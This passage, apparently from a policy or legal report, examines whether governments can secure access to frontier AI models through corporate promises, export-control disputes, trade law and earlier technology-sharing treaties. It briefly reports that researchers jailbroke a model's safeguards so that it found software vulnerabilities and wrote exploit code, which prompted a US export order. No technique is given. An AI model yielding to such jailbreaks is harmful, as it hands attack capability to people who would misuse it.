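A company can rewrite such promises, too. OpenAI's mission statement in 2016 and 2017, reproduced by Fortune (2026), included making AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The current mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which does not require an even distribution. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still promises to resist concentrated power and put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". He does not repeat the promise to assist a rival project, though he expects that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with other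 projects on safety before going further. He also says OpenAI must be prepared to change its positions.

**OpenAI's agreement with California.** Parts of OpenAI's mission have legal force because OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice (2025), OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After Delaware and California intervened, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation.

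The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI contains several firm duties. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release, and the company must publish the Charter and report publicly on its progress every year. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the plan, calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission.

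One clause requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the models, staff and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. If the nonprofit chose to run a programme for public hospitals, it could therefore require the company to supply the model. It probably could not give away the weights, because any sharing of intellectual property must preserve its value.

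This comes closer than anything else in developers' promises to an enforceable duty to share frontier AI, but the company owes it to the nonprofit. The memorandum applies only to its parties, who must take disputes to a court in San Francisco. California could sue there, but the ministry could only ask the nonprofit for help. The nonprofit and the company also share directors, since the memorandum requires only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board.

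Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of its early donors, got a trial on his claim that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by becoming a business. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the case, according to DW. Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved* (2026) points out that the court never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. A foreign ministry that had given OpenAI nothing would find it harder to get a trial.

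Anthropic, like OpenAI's business, is a public benefit corporation. Its directors may pursue the "long-term benefit of humanity" alongside profit, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that they must balance the two. Under the Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023), only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over that balance. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

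Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so the lower threshold now applies, and a government's pension fund could meet it. But the right to sue would not secure access to the company's models. Delaware judges give directors wide discretion, and under the law directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's public purpose would benefit them. A court might order the board to consider humanity's interests properly, but it would be very unlikely to order the company to give models to a particular hospital. Shareholders also receive a statement on the company's public benefit at least every two years, but under the Delaware Code the company need not publish it unless its own rules require it to.

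Anthropic has an additional safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold special shares that let them elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents it as a way to strengthen the company's commitment to its mission. Under the terms Anthropic described before its listing, the company and some large, long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust, but outside beneficiaries could not. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter doubt that such arrangements last. Their Harvard paper, reported by Fortune (2026), compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company where the guardians of its social mission came into open conflict with its owner.

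At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Zhipu, made voluntary commitments on frontier AI safety. They promised to publish plans for managing severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within limits they had set themselves. They also agreed to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details too sensitive to publish. The commitments did not name the ministry as one of these actors, though a company could choose to share the details with it.

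Several developers published the promised plans, but no forum existed to hear complaints about compliance. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a detailed safety report. Google replied that it had kept its commitments.

California then turned part of this voluntary practice into law. A September 2025 statute requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report certain critical incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. A government can therefore make a developer's promise binding quite quickly when it wants to. But the incident reports are confidential and California has no duty to share them with the ministry, so the ministry may not receive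 the information.

The ministry has a better chance with the access schemes that developers run for governments and researchers, because a signed agreement can name a recipient and a quantity. OpenAI and Anthropic offer free credits to some outside researchers, including those who study safety. OpenAI for Countries, announced in May 2025, helps governments build data centers and adapt ChatGPT, and the partner countries also invest. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced $50 million in funding, technology and support for AI in African primary health care, starting in Rwanda. The next month, Anthropic signed a memorandum with Rwanda's government that covers health and education.

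These schemes could give the hospitals more than any treaty does now. But a government has no claim if the company turns it down, and only the rights in its agreement if the company accepts it. If a developer promises 200 hospitals free use for three years, the ministry can try to enforce that promise as a contract. If the developer instead signs a memorandum of cooperation and reserves the right to end the service, the ministry may have little to enforce.

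| Promise | Who could sue | For what | What the ministry could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Nobody directly | Nothing definite | An argument in public |
| OpenAI's agreement with California | California, or OpenAI itself | Compliance with its terms | Free access, if the nonprofit decides to provide it |
| Public benefit status | Shareholders above the threshold | Proper balancing by the directors | Nothing, except as an investor |
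| Seoul commitments | Nobody under the commitments themselves | Nothing | Whatever the developer publishes |
| A signed access agreement | The recipient | What the agreement promises | The agreed service, for the agreed period |

Regulators can act against a developer that makes deceptive claims about what it is doing, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. But a vague promise to benefit humanity is hard to prove false, and these laws would compensate misled customers or investors, not hospitals that the company never served.

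### Treaties that already place duties on companies

Treaties can impose duties on private parties as well as states. Under the 1992 convention on oil pollution liability, the owner of a tanker must compensate people for damage from a spill, up to a limit, even if nobody was negligent. The owner of a large tanker must also carry insurance. Victims sue in the national courts of the country where the damage occurred, and they can do so without their government bringing the claim and without proving that the tanker acted for a state. Courts in other states that are party to the convention must normally recognise the judgment.

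A companion convention created a fund for damage that the shipowner cannot cover. Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of seaborne oil a year in a member state can be required to pay into it. States report how much oil their companies received, and the fund bills those companies. An AI treaty could copy this method by charging developers according to their revenue or computing power. The money could pay for hospitals' access to AI as well as for damage.

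The oil conventions show that states can create duties for private companies, including a duty to pay for losses that those companies did not cause. Each party had to put the rules into its national law and give its courts the power to apply them, which states have not done for AI. The United States never joined the 1992 conventions and relies on its own oil pollution law. If the United States, home to most of the large AI developers, also stayed out of an AI fund, the fund would have few companies to bill.

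The oil industry also had a reason to accept the scheme, because spills were already leading to lawsuits and a common system limited what each shipowner owed. AI developers might accept a similar bargain over the damage their models cause. They have less reason to accept a bargain over access to those models, since nobody can currently sue them for charging too much.

International law can reach a developer if its home state agrees to write the duty into national law. Governments and international bodies can also bind a company by contract, as they have done with drug makers and seabed miners. Both routes require consent, which the home state or the developer is free to refuse unless it wants something in return.

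## The United States order of June 2026 that cut off foreign access to two AI models

A developer's consent does not guarantee access either. In June 2026, Anthropic wanted to serve customers around the world, but the US government ordered it to stop serving foreigners.

### Eighteen days in June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme.

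On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Its main sentence required a licence before Anthropic could export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The order therefore covered many foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees.

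Lutnick did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list. Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) cites a source as saying that more than 100 companies and institutions would regain access. Anthropic described them as US organisations. Fable remained unavailable. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

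### What the government feared and what Anthropic disputed

In his letter Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause of the order was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

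David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The administration says it first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours" (IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

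Anthropic disputed both the danger and the procedure. It found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

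Anthropic's tests are the most detailed public evidence on the jailbreak, but they come from the company with the most to lose. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", but he referred questions about the analysis to another part of the department, according to S&P Global (2026). Four members of Congress had already asked for the technical evidence and the criteria for lifting the ban, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

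The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* quotes Lutnick's list of the conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards and releases for these and future models. The company also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It promised the government early access to its most capable new models and computing power to test them.

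Anthropic made all these promises to the United States and gave foreign governments none of the same rights, although the filter presumably made the model safer for their citizens too.

### The effect on allies

The shutdown cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, kept access to an earlier preview of Mythos, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

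Britain reportedly asked for an exemption. *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, published by The Next Web, recounts that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting even a close ally would be "completely illogical", in a report that Awesome Capital (2026) reposted. Both sources are anonymous and could be the same person. The public record shows no British exemption before Washington lifted the controls for everyone.

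The Next Web also reports that British hospitals were among the users whose tools suddenly stopped working. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few hospitals could have come to rely on it, and hospitals could go back to an older Claude model. A similar order would do much more damage to hospitals that had used a model for a year.

At a summit in France from 15 to 17 June, leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. President Macron said he expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

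The dispute continued after the controls ended because the US government still influenced who could use Mythos. European allies were pressing for access before the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. In *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, however, Stanciuc (2026) expected the official programme to barely mention the issue. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a United Arab Emirates official asks that partners be included in decisions on such controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

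### Did the United States have to keep access open, consult or give notice?

Customary law supports the American position by default. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice considered a US trade embargo on Nicaragua and held that a state may stop trading with another when it likes, unless a treaty or some other specific obligation prevents it.

Solidarity does not create that obligation, because a government cannot show that solidarity binds states generally. If the duty to cooperate applies to AI at all, it might have required the United States to discuss the problem in good faith. Lutnick discussed access with G7 leaders three days after his letter, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*. A duty to negotiate would probably not have required him to do so before sending the letter.

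The duty to prevent harm would at most have required a warning. If US officials believed that a jailbreak had turned Fable into a weapon, they had reason to alert other governments, because attackers could have used it against foreign hospitals from the day of its release. They may have done so privately. But the duty may not cover this danger, because it depended on attackers choosing to misuse the model.

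**Trade in services.** The Commerce Department treated access to the models as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is a strained reading of US regulations, because a user who sends a question over the internet never receives the model's weights. Such use looks more like a service in trade law. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which binds all WTO members, covers services that a company in one country supplies to customers in another.

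However, GATS mainly protects companies that want to sell in a foreign market. The case Antigua won in 2005 concerned foreign gambling websites that the United States had shut out. The June 2026 order instead stopped a US company from selling abroad, and GATS has no general ban on that. The WTO agreement on goods does ban most export restrictions, so a foreign government could try to cite Washington's use of the word "export" to argue that the agreement applies. But WTO members have never settled whether software delivered online counts as a good, and paying to use a model differs considerably from buying software.

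Foreign companies inside the United States might have had a stronger case. A member that has opened a sector under GATS must normally treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own. If an American bank was on Lutnick's list, it could use Mythos 5 from late June to find weaknesses in its systems, while a British competitor's New York branch could not. Britain could have complained about that, but the health ministry had no such complaint because its hospitals are customers abroad and do not compete in the American market.

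GATS also requires members to publish general measures that affect trade in services. A confidential letter to one company probably falls outside this rule.

If a government had found a breach, the United States would surely have relied on the security exception in Article XIV *bis* of GATS. The exception lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only if the action concerns services that supply a military establishment, concerns nuclear materials, or is taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations".

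The United States has long argued that each state is the only judge of its own security. A WTO panel rejected this view in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), which concerned an almost identical exception for goods. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel divided the decision between the state and the judges:

1. The judges decide whether the required circumstances exist. An emergency can be an armed conflict, or a serious crisis or heightened tension, but ordinary political or economic disputes are not enough.
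2. The state defines its own essential security interests. It must do so in good faith, and it may not relabel a trade interest as a security interest to escape its obligations.
3. The state also decides what is necessary, provided that the measure has a minimally plausible connection with those interests.

Russia won, because its conflict with Ukraine clearly amounted to an emergency.

The United States would have had most trouble defending the June order at the first step, because a jailbreak is a technical problem, not an emergency between states. Relations with China and Russia might be tense enough to qualify, but in December 2022 WTO panels rejected a similar American defence of steel and aluminium tariffs because they found no emergency. The United States could argue instead that it was preventing services to foreign military establishments, which is close to the reason Lutnick gave.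 Judges would then have to decide whether the part of the exception on military establishments covers services to foreign forces as well as a country's own.

A complainant could cite the government's quarrel with Anthropic as evidence of bad faith. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the June order. But a grudge against an American company would not show that the order was a disguised trade measure against foreigners.

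The third step would be easy to satisfy. A worldwide ban is at least a plausible response to Lutnick's fear of diversion, since a Chinese or Russian agent could open an account in London. The ban may have been much wider than necessary, but under the panel's test that is largely for the state to judge.

A member that uses the exception must inform the WTO's services council "to the fullest extent possible" of the measure and its end. This is the closest these trade rules come to a duty to give notice, but it sets no deadline and does not require advance warning. Winning a case would also be of limited use. The United States stopped the steel rulings from taking effect by appealing them to the WTO's Appellate Body, which lost its quorum in December 2019.

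Under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO members must consult whenever one of them believes that its security is threatened. Britain could have asked for consultations if it believed that losing access to Mythos threatened its security. The United States would have had to take part, but not to restore access. Article 3 requires members to build up their capacity to resist armed attack, partly through mutual aid, but does not specify which aid.

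Pax Silica, the US-led declaration on cooperation in AI supply chains, gives its signatories even less to rely on. The EU and several European governments joined it in late June, while the controls were still in force, and signing it did not give them access to the models.

Some older treaties of friendship and commerce contain firmer promises. The International Court of Justice found in 1986 that the United States embargo on Nicaragua had broken one of these treaties, despite its security exception. In October 2018, in a provisional order under a 1955 treaty with Iran, the Court told the United States to stop its renewed sanctions from obstructing exports of medicines and medical devices to Iran. Diagnostic software can be a medical device, so a health ministry should check whether its country has a similar treaty. Such protection may not last. The United States announced on the day of the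 Court's order that it was leaving the Iran treaty.

The United States therefore probably had no general duty to keep access open, or to consult or notify other governments before acting. Kessler told Congress that letters of this kind also do not require the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications can involve.

### No government appears to have alleged a breach

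Governments complained about their dependence, not about a violation of international law. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters, "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). He concluded that countries should diversify. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, called the cut-off "another wake-up call" for Europe, according to Kerry's *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026). Macron tried to negotiate a way round the ban. Britain reportedly asked for an exemption, which presupposes that Washington was free to grant or refuse one.

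States do make legal complaints about export controls when they think they have a case. China filed one at the WTO in December 2022 over American restrictions on chips.

Even so, the silence in June is only weak evidence of opinio juris. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions on customary law, a failure to react over time can show that states accept a practice as lawful, but only if they were able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. The controls lasted eighteen days, and allies who wanted the models back had good reason not to accuse the United States of wrongdoing. They may also have raised legal objections in private.

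The silence does more damage to the claim that customary law already guarantees access, because no government seems to have made that claim even after a very public cut-off of close allies. If such orders become common and governments keep responding only with requests and investment in their own models, the United States will have a better argument that everyone accepts the orders as lawful. A government that disagrees could say so in a short diplomatic note while it negotiates.

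### Could the order have protected other countries?

US officials can fairly reply that a foreign hospital gains nothing from a model that helps criminals break into its network. If Fable's safeguards had failed badly, keeping it online would have endangered users everywhere, and switching it off would have been a reasonable way to meet the duty to prevent harm abroad. One official told the New York Post that the government was working with Anthropic to make the models safe for all users worldwide. Customers regained access to the model after eighteen days, with a better filter in place.

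This defence is stronger for Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was considered by Anthropic itself to be better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It is weaker for Fable because, if Anthropic's tests are right, attackers could get the same help from models that remained on sale, including a Chinese one.

The terms of the order also suggest that other countries' safety was not its main purpose. Lutnick restricted access by nationality, so an American criminal could legally have kept using Fable if Anthropic had been able to identify its American customers. On the first day, an official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the models had to stay locked until the US national security apparatus was hardened. Two weeks later, American organisations regained access to Mythos for their own defence, but foreign defenders were still waiting for it.

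### What a willing company can offer

Anthropic had planned to give about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on which foreign partners could get access. The Commerce Department can impose controls again. In the letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the approved list "at any time".

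The government may not need a formal order to restrict access to a model, because its requests are hard to refuse. In the same month, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited it to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers", but the company complied. Kessler later told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the government's voluntary review process.

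If Anthropic had signed a contract on 9 June to give the ministry's hospitals free use of Fable for three years, it would have had to stop providing it three days later. The ministry would probably have had no claim for damages, because commercial contracts commonly excuse a supplier whose government forbids it to perform. The free credits and national partnerships that developers now offer carry the same risk.

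A Brazilian ministry that ran open weights on its own chips to avoid depending on an American developer would still depend on the United States government, which controls exports of many advanced chips. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. The ministry could therefore need US permission to buy its chips.

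Voluntary programmes therefore cannot secure access, however generous the company. The ministry needs the developer to promise to supply the model and the developer's home state to promise not to block the supply except on agreed grounds.

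## How earlier agreements made owners of technology share it

Governments have tried before to obtain valuable technology from unwilling companies. Since 1982 they have written rules on mining machinery, patented know-how, vaccines and genetic data. The most successful scheme has raised $350 million and secured about 11% of the vaccine that companies would make in a future influenza pandemic, while the least successful had raised $7,085 by October 2026.

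Perhaps owners share technology when they need something that other countries control. The five attempts below mostly support this, although drug companies have also licensed HIV medicines for poor countries without an obvious need of that kind.

### Mining machines for the deep seabed

Lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on the floor of the Pacific, beyond any country's waters. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed that this seabed belong to everyone. The General Assembly agreed in a 1970 declaration, and the United States voted for it. Article 136 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea then made the seabed and its resources "the common heritage of mankind". No state may claim any of it. The International Seabed Authority licenses mining on behalf of humanity and is supposed to share the proceeds fairly.

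Few companies knew how to mine at such depths, so developing countries feared that they would own a share of minerals they could never reach. The Convention therefore made companies share their technology as a condition of a mining contract:

1. The company proposed an area large enough for two mines. The Authority kept one of the two sites for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority itself would run.
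2. The company promised to supply its technology to the Enterprise if the Enterprise could not buy anything equally good on the open market. A developing country that mined a reserved site could claim the same.
3. If the technology belonged to a supplier, the company had to obtain the supplier's written assurance that it would share too. Without that assurance, the company could not use the technology.
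4. The Enterprise could call on these promises until ten years after it began commercial production.

A company that broke its promise risked fines and, in serious cases, the loss of its contract. None of the other agreements puts as much pressure on owners. Even so, the company would only have had to sell its technology to the Enterprise, on "fair and reasonable commercial terms".

The United States was one of four states that voted against the Convention, and forced technology transfer was among President Reagan's main objections. Britain and West Germany did not sign. These countries and several others passed their own seabed mining laws, so their companies could get a licence at home without accepting the Authority's terms. Metal prices also fell, and companies had little reason to start mining soon.

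By November 1993 the Convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect, but nearly all came from developing countries. Without the industrial states, the Authority would have had little money and hardly any miners to license. The owners of the technology therefore had the stronger bargaining position, and the developing countries gave way. A 1994 agreement changed the seabed rules so that the article on forced transfer "shall not apply". The Enterprise and developing countries must look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they fail, the Authority may ask companies and their governments to help them buy it on commercial terms, with full protection for intellectual property. Most industrial states then joined the Convention, but the United States still has not.

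To get a contract, companies still have to offer a second site and train people from developing countries. But nobody has yet mined the international seabed commercially, so the Authority has had no mining proceeds to share.

The United States may soon license such mining on its own. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 law, and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days. The company expects a decision from the US ocean agency, NOAA, by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Schuler (2026) reported in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* that a second applicant, Deep Sea Minerals, passed an early stage of the same process in June.

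Two conservation groups have sued NOAA over The Metals Company's exploration application. One of them, the Center for Biological Diversity, says in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) that the agency released none of the relevant documents for public review. The suit is about American procedure, and a victory would not make the company share anything with other countries.

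The Metals Company has already benefited from the sharing scheme through its subsidiary in Nauru, which holds rights in a site that the Authority had reserved for developing countries. James (2026) objects in *A Vancouver Company’s Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed* that the American process lets companies bypass UN protections. The United States replies that it never joined the Convention and that mining is a freedom of the high seas. Lawyers disagree about whether the common heritage principle also binds non-members as customary law.

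The Authority still controls something of value, because an American permit does not oblige any other country to recognise the company's right to a site or its minerals. This may be a serious drawback for a company that needs ships, processing plants or customers in countries that belong to the Convention. A company that can manage without them has little reason to accept the Authority's terms.

### Incentives for the poorest countries

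Rich states accepted a different duty when they created the WTO. Under Article 66.2 of its TRIPS agreement, which has applied since 1995, developed members "shall provide incentives to enterprises and institutions in their territories" to encourage technology transfer to the least developed members and help them create "a sound and viable technological base".

Under Article 66.2 of TRIPS, a WTO treaty, developed countries "shall" provide incentives for their companies and institutions to transfer technology to least-developed countries, and WTO panels can hear complaints. But the article requires only the incentives. A government could offer companies a tax break for sharing technology with Malawi, for example, and arguably comply even if no company took it up. Moon (2008), in *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?*, mentions a stricter reading, under which the incentives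 must also work.

Moon read all 830 pages of the reports that developed members had filed on the article from 1999 to 2007. She looked for signs that the duty had led to something new, and defined technology transfer generously, counting scholarships and support for schools. Of the 292 programmes in the reports, only 90 specifically targeted least developed WTO members, and only 64 of those, or 22% of all the programmes, also involved some transfer of technology.

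Some of the entries had little to do with Article 66.2. Spain listed a database of Spanish-language patents for Latin America, though by Moon's account none of the least developed countries is there. (Haiti, whose request for information led to the first reports, is in the Caribbean.) Australia listed about $300 million of help with governance, and Ireland said it was not involved in technology transfer. Only Sweden explicitly linked a programme to the article. Governments had a strong incentive to make their efforts look good in these reports, so their actual efforts were probably worse than reported.

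Governments later reported far more programmes. van Weelde, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reflection on the implementation of Decision on Implementation of Article 66.2*, analysed 708 for 2018 to 2020 alone. But a count of programmes does not show whether any factory or laboratory gained technology it would otherwise have lacked. Watal and Caminero (2017), in *Least-developed countries, transfer of technology*, reviewed the reports for 2003 to 2016 and found that members still understood "transfer of technology" and "incentives" differently. The poorest members complained in 2018 that many reports still listed programmes for other countries.

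Members are still discussing what might count as an incentive, three decades after the duty took effect. According to *TRIPS Council considers technology transfer, digitalization and non-violation complaints*, a group of developing countries has proposed a list of examples and described the incentives on it as voluntary and non-binding.

Moon treats Article 66.2 as one side of a bargain in which poorer countries protected foreign intellectual property and expected technology in return. The bargain gave them little leverage afterwards. They had accepted the WTO agreements as a package and could not withdraw their consent to TRIPS alone if the technology did not arrive. The least developed members have also won repeated extensions that excuse them from most TRIPS duties, currently until July 2034, so they don't yet provide much of the protection that companies wanted. No least developed country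 has brought a WTO case under Article 66.2, and such a case would be hard to win without an agreed measure of what a rich member owes.

### Influenza viruses in exchange for vaccines

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the laboratory network of the World Health Organization (WHO). It had learned that a foreign company was using an Indonesian sample to develop a vaccine that most Indonesians would probably never receive. By then the virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it.

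Influenza viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need up-to-date samples, which they get through WHO's network. Companies therefore risked losing their supply if other countries followed Indonesia's example. After four years of talks, the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. According to Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries' claims, the framework was a response to unequal access to vaccines during the H5N1 and H1N1 outbreaks.

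The framework itself is soft law, but it requires anyone outside the network who receives the viruses to sign a binding contract with WHO. In the model contract that WHO attached to the framework in 2011, a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs has to choose at least two of six options:

- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it comes off the production line
- reserve at least 10% of it for WHO at affordable prices
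- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms, with affordable royalties
- license that technology free of royalties, either to those manufacturers or to WHO, which can pass it on

The 10% is negotiable between 5% and 20%. Companies that make other products, such as diagnostic kits, choose one option from a similar list, which also includes training laboratories. Universities and research institutes only have to consider contributing. If talks fail, disputes go to binding arbitration on conditions that the two sides agree on.

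A vaccine maker can meet its obligations by choosing the first two options, which require it to share doses but not technology. Countries that receive the doses would still depend on the same company in the next pandemic.

The framework also collects money from manufacturers that use the network, which together pay $28 million a year, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. WHO spends the money on preparing for a pandemic, responding to one and running the framework. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that it had raised $350 million and supported 86 countries by the framework's fifteenth anniversary. That total equals about twelve and a half years of payments at the current rate, so companies have largely paid, even though an Assembly resolution cannot bind them.

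The contracts have produced larger promises. WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* lists 15 agreements with makers of vaccines and antivirals, 2 with large diagnostics companies and 76 with academic and research institutions. It includes only contracts in force, which may explain why the anniversary total is higher, at more than 100. Besides the 11% of future vaccine production, WHO has secured 250,000 diagnostic kits and up to 5 million courses of antivirals. The vaccine share is about four times the amount "available during the H1N1 pandemic" of 2009, presumably meaning available to WHO.

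These numbers have not been tested in practice, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. WHO's contracts also bind only the companies, so a government might stop a factory on its territory from exporting the promised doses. India did this with Covid-19 vaccines in 2021, and the main international programme for poorer countries lost much of its expected supply.

Companies may also find ways to avoid the contracts. Each shipment of virus comes with a notice that the recipient must sign a contract, so the virus can arrive before the company has promised anything. A laboratory can also build a virus from its published genetic sequence, and sequence data is not among the materials that trigger a contract under the framework. In 2019 the Assembly amended the framework so that some companies that use the viruses only indirectly must also sign (WHO, *Pandemic influenza preparedness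 framework*, 2022).

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

During the Covid-19 pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccines, and developing countries wanted a similar bargain for every dangerous pathogen. On 20 May 2025, the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. Under Article 12, each participating manufacturer is to give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, medicines and tests for the pathogen causing a pandemic emergency. It must donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the share for WHO to buy at affordable prices.

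The 20% figure dates from the first full draft, which governments discussed in early 2023. KEI (2023), a group that campaigns on access to medicines, pointed out that it was then only one of several options, with half donated and half sold cheaply. After two years of bargaining, the figure was unchanged and had become central to the scheme. However, it applies only to manufacturers that agree to take part, and the word "target" gives them some discretion over how much they provide above the 10% minimum.

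The agreement is much weaker on technology. It encourages transfer "as mutually agreed", which, according to a footnote, means that the owner transfers it willingly. The EU's negotiators insisted on nearly the same terms for medicines at the Human Rights Council that summer.

None of this applies yet. The agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts an annex setting out how countries share pathogens and what companies owe in return. It then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. On 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave negotiators another year, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026).

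In July the African countries and the EU each proposed a model for the annex. Both models include legally binding contracts and a laboratory network coordinated by WHO. They differ on who holds samples and genetic sequences, the conditions under which users get them, and when users' obligations begin. More than 80 states, mostly developing countries, had already proposed standard contracts in December 2025. Governments also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms that WHO would use in negotiations with each company.

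*PABS IGWG7 Debriefing of Informals* (2026) reports that delegations disagree about what a laboratory must sign before it receives a sample. Some insist that the shipping agreement include duties to share benefits. Others would accept a firm promise to sign a contract later, or just a notice that WHO expects one. Once a company has a sample, it has much less reason to sign a demanding contract, so countries that want vaccines have good reason to insist that the duties be in the shipping agreement.

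The September round ended without consensus, even on the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential, though *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) found that positions were moving closer. After another round in November, governments repeated their aim of finishing in time for the May 2027 Assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

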